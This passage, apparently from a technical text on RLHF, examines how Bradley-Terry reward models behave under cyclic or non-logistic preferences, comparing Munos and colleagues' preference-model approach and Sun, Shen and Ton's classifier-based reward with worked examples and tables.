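Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a policy $\pi$, and annotators prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability $P(y \succ z)$. Setting the derivative of the expected Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

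$$\sum_z \pi(z)\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z \pi(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

for every response that $\pi$ can produce. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate against $\pi$, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. This is the feature-matching condition of MaxEnt IRL, with a separate feature for each response. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the scores rank responses by their average win rate against whatever the policy happens to write.

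A cycle shows how much this can matter. Three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each annotator is perfectly consistent. Yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry scores for different sampling policies are:

| Share of A, B and C in the samples | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
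| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The response that beats the most common one gets the highest score. The annotators are the same in every row, so none of these rewards represents their preferences better than the others. If a developer alternates between training the policy and collecting new comparisons, the highest-scoring response can keep changing. A policy that mostly writes B learns to write A, the next round of comparisons favors C, and the round after that favors B again.

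The result also depends on the mix of annotators. Munos and colleagues construct another cycle in which a tiny change in the proportions of three groups changes which response scores highest, so a policy that maximizes the score switches completely to that response.

Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. This model can represent cyclic preferences, and with unlimited data its predictions don't depend on how the developer sampled the pairs. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, rather than one that maximizes a reward. For the three annotators above, that policy produces each response a third of the time. On a summarization task, a large language model acting as judge preferred the summaries of one such policy to those of an RLHF policy 60% of the time. They warn against treating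 this as evidence that their method is better, since the two methods rely on different learned models. Their method is also no longer IRL, because it never infers a reward.

### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton accept that Bradley-Terry may give the wrong probabilities, but argue that a reward model only needs *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward. They assume that annotators are more likely to be right when the true gap is larger, which allows for logistic and Gaussian noise but not cyclic preferences. They prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels also orders most pairs correctly. The proof requires agreement above 85%, which no model can reach if annotators are wrong more than 15% of the time.

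Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two examples, label the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss, and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The score is the predicted log-odds of a win.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, this score is the log-odds of the response's average win rate against the sampled responses. The condition Munos and colleagues derived implies that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by the same average. The two methods therefore rank the responses to a prompt in the same order when pairs are drawn independently from one policy, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds. This order is correct if a better response is more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent, as it is under Gaussian noise.

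When the noise in comparisons isn't logistic, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses incorrectly, depending on which pairs the developer picks. Suppose the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 2.1, 2, 0 and 1.05, and the noise in each comparison is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators compare only A with D, D with C, and B with C. A beats D 85.3% of the time, and D beats C equally often. Bradley-Terry converts each of these rates into a reward difference of 1.76, so A scores 3.52 above C. B beats C 97.7% of the time, so B scores 3.76 above C. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although annotators who compared the two would slightly favor A.

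Sun, Shen and Ton tested more than 12,000 setups, combining six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations) with two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six noise levels, three kinds of reward model, four dataset sizes and five random seeds. Existing reward models served as the true reward and supplied the labels, with logistic noise that made 5% to 38% of them wrong. The researchers evaluated each learned reward by *best-of-n* selection, in which they generated 500 answers to each test prompt with the language model and used the learned reward to select one.

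The classifiers generally selected better answers than Bradley-Terry, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance also fell less as the labels got noisier. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry rule, so these results can't show what happens when the rule is false. The classifiers' advantage presumably comes from differences in how well the methods learn from limited data.

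Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the learned rewards, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, because larger gaps in quality are easier to judge. But the simulated annotators had scores for both answers on a single scale, which a person comparing a poem with a proof doesn't have.

Best-of-n selection is the most favorable test for this argument, because a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores. Take three responses with true scores of 5, 1 and 0 that a developer samples equally often, and a policy trained with a uniform reference and λ = 1:

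| Response | True score | Average win rate | Classifier's score | Policy from true scores | Policy from classifier's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 82.5% | 1.55 | 97.6% | 81.6% |
| B | 1 | 41.6% | −0.34 | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| C | 0 | 25.9% | −1.05 | 0.7% | 6.0% |

The classifier ranks the responses correctly, but the policy writes the two worse ones much more often. Lowering λ would help with A but wouldn't fully correct the policy, because the gap between A and B is 4 times the gap between B and C in the true scores and only 2.6 times in the classifier's. The developer also has to use one λ for all prompts. If the scores are too compressed on some prompts and not on others, the policy improves too little on the first group or drifts too far on the second.

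The size of the gaps between scores also matters when results are uncertain, as with the safe payment and the gamble. If an assistant can either write B reliably or try a harder approach that produces A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, the harder approach has the higher expected score under the true scores (1.25 to 1), but B has the higher expected score under the classifier's (−0.34 to −0.40).

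Even exact Bradley-Terry scores may not determine which policy people prefer. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69, where the policy can write the second only if it writes the first twice as often. Mixing the first two in that proportion gives an average score of 0.73, higher than always writing the third. Yet people would choose the third response over the mixture 50.5% of the time. The mixture has the higher average because a third of its responses score 2.20, but in a direct comparison each win counts the same, however large the difference in scores.
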